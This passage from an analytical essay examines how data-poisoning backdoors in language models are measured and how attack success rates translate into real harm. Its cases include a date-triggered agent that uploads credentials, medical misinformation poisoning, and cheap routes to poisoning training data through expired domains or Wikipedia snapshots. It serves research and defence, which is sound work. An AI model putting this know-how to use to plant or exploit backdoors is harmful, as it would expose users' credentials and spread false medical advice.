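After pretraining, the smallest model looks more vulnerable than the middle one, but after GRPO its rate is only a quarter as high. The 30.2% average is also misleading, because the three runs scored 85.0%, about 4% and 1.3%. After SFT, all three scored between 84% and 98%, so two dangerous models had looked almost harmless earlier. The model that scored 85.0% produced the command quite often without having learned the chat format, so the lack of that format doesn't always prevent the attack.

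Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In five runs across all three model sizes, the command never appeared after post-training. But their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiments, and the behaviour was more complex than producing gibberish. The failure therefore can't be attributed to post-training alone.

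### Which stage to measure

Researchers who want to know whether a given number of poisoned points can teach a model a behaviour should measure the attack success rate directly after the poisoned stage, provided that the model can already show the behaviour then. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German partly because a pretrained model can produce both, and it rarely does so in reply to ordinary English text. Anthropic gives vulnerable code as an example of an output that researchers can often measure reliably only after fine-tuning the model for the task.

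For harmful compliance, by contrast, ASR becomes informative only once safety training has taught the model to refuse. Before that, a pretrained model continues harmful text with more harmful text even if nobody has poisoned it, so ASR would be high for a clean model too.

To support a claim about the risk to users, researchers need to measure the attack success rate on the model people use, after all post-training and in the finished product's prompt format. Souly and colleagues measured the 250-document result at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't provide this evidence. If a developer publishes a model for others to adapt, researchers should also test it after the kinds of fine-tuning that customers are likely to do.

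To claim that later training removes a backdoor, researchers need rates from before and after it. They also need a clean model that has gone through the same stages, because post-training can change the baseline rate. The share of the effect that survives is then

(later ASR − later baseline) / (earlier ASR − earlier baseline)

With baselines of zero, this gives 20% for the 7-billion-parameter agent of Zhan and colleagues. For the single run of Hu and colleagues it gives 10,000%, which is not a meaningful measure of the backdoor's survival. The earlier rate was low mostly because the model could not act as an agent. In such cases, researchers first need to test the pretrained model in a format it can handle, such as plain text that leads up to a command.

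## What does the rate say about real harm?

Researchers measure ASR on a model that has already trained on the poison, using inputs that already contain the trigger. Outside the laboratory, the poisoned points first have to get into the training data, the backdoor has to install and last until release, and somebody has to send the trigger. The damage then depends on what the output does. As a rough product,

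expected damage per day = E × I × N × t × (ASR − b) × d

E is the chance that enough poisoned points enter the data, and I is the chance that the backdoor installs and survives later training. N is the number of prompts per day, t is the share of them that contain the trigger, b is the baseline rate, and d is the average damage per success. ASR is the attack success rate in models where the backdoor installed. An average over all runs already includes failed installations, so multiplying it by I would count them twice.

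The following own illustration compares two backdoors in a model that receives a billion prompts a day:

| | Rare trigger | Common trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with the trigger | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Triggered prompts per day | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| ASR | 90% | 1% |
| Successes per day | 90 | 10,000 |

The backdoor with the much lower ASR produces over a hundred times as many bad outputs. But at such low rates, the baseline matters a lot. If a clean model gave the same output on 0.9% of the triggered prompts, 9,000 of the 10,000 bad outputs would have happened anyway.

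Experiments usually leave t out, although it varies enormously between triggers. Ordinary users would almost never type the invented tag that Souly and colleagues used in their gibberish experiments. The SilentCall trigger was any date in 2026, so it would appear in every conversation that year with an agent whose instructions always state the date.

When the trigger is rare, false activations can outnumber real ones. If the first backdoor also fired on one in a million prompts without the trigger, that would add 1,000 bad outputs a day to the 90. Testers would struggle to notice this, because even if they tried 1,000 prompts without the trigger and saw no false activations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or 3.7 million prompts a day.

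### When the attacker supplies the trigger

Attackers can supply the trigger themselves instead of waiting for other users to type it. An attacker may type it into the model to get help with something the model would normally refuse, or put it where a model will read it. Anthropic gives the example of embedding triggers in websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve content from those sites.

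A low ASR may be enough for an attacker who can retry. If tries are independent and cost one cent each, a success costs about a dollar on average at an ASR of 1% and about a cent at 90%, a difference few attackers would care about.

They would care more if failed tries could expose them. Suppose that each failure carries a 5% chance that the provider closes the attacker's account. With a success rate of p per try, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

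p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

This is about 17% for an ASR of 1% and over 99% for an ASR of 90%. A high ASR therefore matters most to an attacker who has few attempts, and much less to one who can easily open new accounts.

Some attackers can't retry on the same victim but can reach many victims at once. If a thousand agents each read a page containing the trigger, an ASR of 1% means about ten successes. An attacker who would accept access to any company would probably succeed, but one targeting a particular company would probably fail.

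### The same rate for different behaviours

An ASR of 90% can describe a model that writes gibberish, switches to German, complies with harmful requests, or runs the wrong command. People who receive gibberish or an unexpected answer in German notice at once and can rephrase the prompt or use another model. They lose some time, but the damage is serious only if a program acts on the output before anyone reads it.

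When a model complies with a harmful request, the damage depends on what the answer contains and whether the person could have got it elsewhere. A backdoor adds little risk if the unpoisoned model already gives in when someone simply repeats the request, as Llama 2 often did for Chouldechova and colleagues. It adds much more if the model otherwise refuses reliably.

A wrong tool call can do damage before anyone notices it. The SilentCall agent uploaded the user's credentials while carrying out the requested task. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar danger with coding agents, where poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on somebody else's computer.

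When an attack makes an agent upload a password, the first upload causes most of the harm, because uploading the same password again adds almost nothing. Suppose the agent carries out 50 triggered tasks a day, and the attack succeeds independently on each with a probability equal to the ASR. The chance of at least one upload that day is 92% with an ASR of 5%, and almost 100% with an ASR of 90%. The second ASR is 18 times as high, but the risk of losing the password that day is less than a tenth higher. False medical advice is different because each additional false answer can mislead another person.

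The attacks that succeeded with few poisoned documents and the attacks that produced severe outcomes come from different experiments. Anthropic's summary limits the 250-document result to "low-stakes behaviors" and leaves open whether it holds for more harmful ones. Earlier work had found that backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails are harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues tried to plant a malicious command, 250 documents were not enough.

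Others emphasise how little effort or money the attack takes. Anthropic argues that needing only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents may make poisoning more feasible than people believed, because writing 250 documents is trivial compared with writing millions. Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) presents fewer than 300 poisoned files as a concern for enterprise security. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than US$100.

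These readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the chain. Needing only a few poisoned documents makes the poison easier to produce. It doesn't change the damage per success, and it helps with E only if the attacker can get the documents into the data. Similarly, anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so the harder step for an attacker is getting other people to use the altered copy.

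### Harm without a trigger: medical misinformation

A low rate can also matter when the poison has no trigger, because everyone who asks about the affected topic is exposed. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They altered copies of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, and measured how often models trained on these copies produced harmful medical content.

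According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field with it. The resulting models gave more false information about the targeted topics and also produced more harmful content on untargeted medical subjects. An ASR restricted to the targeted topics would not have measured this second effect.

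The researchers then reduced the amount of poison. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

That 4.8% rise could be in percentage points or relative to the baseline. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% share, but gives no figure for a clean model. If both figures describe the same models, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would mean the poison more than tripled the rate, from a baseline of about 2%. A relative rise of 4.8% would mean it added only about a third of a percentage point to a baseline of about 6.7%.

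The statistical evidence favours reading the increase as percentage points. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. By our calculation, using a standard test for two proportions, a rise from 2.2% to 7% would reach that p-value with about 160 answers from each model, while a rise of a third of a point would need about 50,000. Even on the more likely reading, the result is only moderately strong evidence, and Carew notes that it rests on a single training dataset.

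If a million of the billion daily prompts were about vaccines, an attack that raises the rate by 4.8 points would add 48,000 harmful answers a day, even though it would look like a failure beside the backdoors that score 90% or more. This holds only if real questions resemble the test prompts, which may not be true. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the test prompts as adversarial, so ordinary questions might draw out the misinformation less often.

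Standard tests did not detect the damage, since the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. An average over many subjects can hide a narrow problem. If 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concerned vaccines, a model that got all 5 wrong would lose at most half a percentage point. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites the study as a reason not to rely on benchmark scores as the main sign that a medical model is safe.

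Alber and colleagues also estimated that attacking a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. This assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the training data, since both the data and the number of articles are 20 times as large as for the smaller model. The near-constant count found for backdoors with rare triggers is not a good reason to expect a much lower number here, because the training data also contains a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines, which counteracts the false claims. Nobody has tested the estimate at that scale.

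Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not repair the poisoned models. A filter that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established biomedical relationships worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content. Real harm therefore also depends on whether such a filter is used, since it lowers the damage without changing the model. If it worked equally well in practice, only about 8 of every 100 harmful answers would reach a reader. It would also block some good answers, since roughly a fifth of the passages it flagged in the test were harmless.

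### When every user gets a slightly worse model

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, which affects all its users, usually by a small amount each. In the power law that Halder and colleagues fitted to this loss, the damage Δ compares a poisoned and a clean model at the same point in training:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Both perplexities are measured on clean text, and ε is the share of tokens that are poisoned. A Δ of 0.05 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher.

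The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker uses less poison. Dividing the poisoned share by 100 divides the damage by 10,000 when a is 2, by 100 when a is 1, and by only 10 when a is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the loss is smooth and clean training has reached its best possible result. A small share of poison then moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and the loss on clean text rises with the square of that distance. Their language models had exponents that were not whole numbers, so at least one of these conditions must fail in practice. They suggest that the model learns so slowly in some parameter directions that training ends before the clean data has settled them, and that a little poison can move the parameters a long way in those directions. They treat the connection to real language models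 as a hypothesis.

The experiments covered models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and two kinds of poison. In one, random text followed a fixed trigger, and in the other, the trigger led to a French translation of an English document. Halder and colleagues did not measure whether the trigger worked, so the models' ASR could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Both C and a were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training, so which of two models has the larger rise in perplexity can depend on the poison share. In a made-up example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 4 and a = 1.5. At a poison share of 10%, perplexity rises by 10% for the small model and 12.6% for the large one. At 1%, it rises by 1% for the small model and 0.4% for the large one.

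The law may not hold when the share of poisoned data is very small. Halder and colleagues used more poison than researchers who study backdoors do, and they warn against extending the fit to arbitrarily small amounts, so we can't use it to predict what 250 documents do to the general quality of a large model. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of harm. A 1% rise in perplexity could mean that all answers are slightly worse, or that answers on one subject have become useless.

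### Can an attacker get poison into the data?

Most experiments start with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could put it there. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys them controls what later developers download from them.

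At 2023 prices, US$60 a year would have bought enough domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains for each dataset they studied, served no poison, and counted requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have tampered with.

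They then tested whether this kind of control would be enough by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the data), the attack succeeded 60% of the time at making a model give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label, and over 90% of the time at making a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable. The attacker couldn't change the captions, so the researchers had to find images whose existing captions suited the attack, on domains that cost up to US$1,000 in total. The US$60 figure is for the cheapest images regardless of caption, so it understates the price of an attack with a particular goal.

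Their second method concerned Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot preserves any false edit present when it is taken. Carlini and colleagues used the timing of past edits to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

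Some of these attacks are now harder to carry out. Six of the datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who required a match would lose most of them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

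Developers filter the text they collect, so a page planted online may not end up in the training data. If each page had a 10% chance of being included, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to publish about 2,500. At 1%, the attacker would have to publish 25,000, which is still feasible if the pages are generated automatically. The calculation fails if the pages are so similar that one filter removes them all, since publishing more of them wouldn't help.

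Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting material they control into a particular training set, not the exact number of poisoned documents they need. If that is right, the discovery that 250 documents can be enough changes the risk less than it might seem to.

### What has happened so far?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the smaller one, a single domain matched, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, and in 2023 they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their search could detect only this method, so it would not have found poisoned text on a website that the attacker had owned from the start.

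Since then, people have begun to organise poisoning attempts. Besides the Poison Fountain project, there is a Reddit group, r/poison, which gained 46,000 followers between January and August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

The false summary was a real failure that users could see, but it isn't good evidence of training-data poisoning. A search summary can draw on web pages retrieved when the user asks a question, so the false claim could have appeared without changing any model's weights. In that case, the incident is more like the database attack by Zou and colleagues, and removing the pages would end it. A false claim learned in training would remain until the developer retrained or corrected the model.

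Attackers may also prefer easier methods. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. An attacker who hides instructions in a page that an agent reads doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect the page, train on it and release a model.

The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, and outsiders don't know which trigger to try. The rare backdoor in the first illustration would produce 90 bad outputs a day among a billion prompts, and the people who received them would probably take them for ordinary mistakes.
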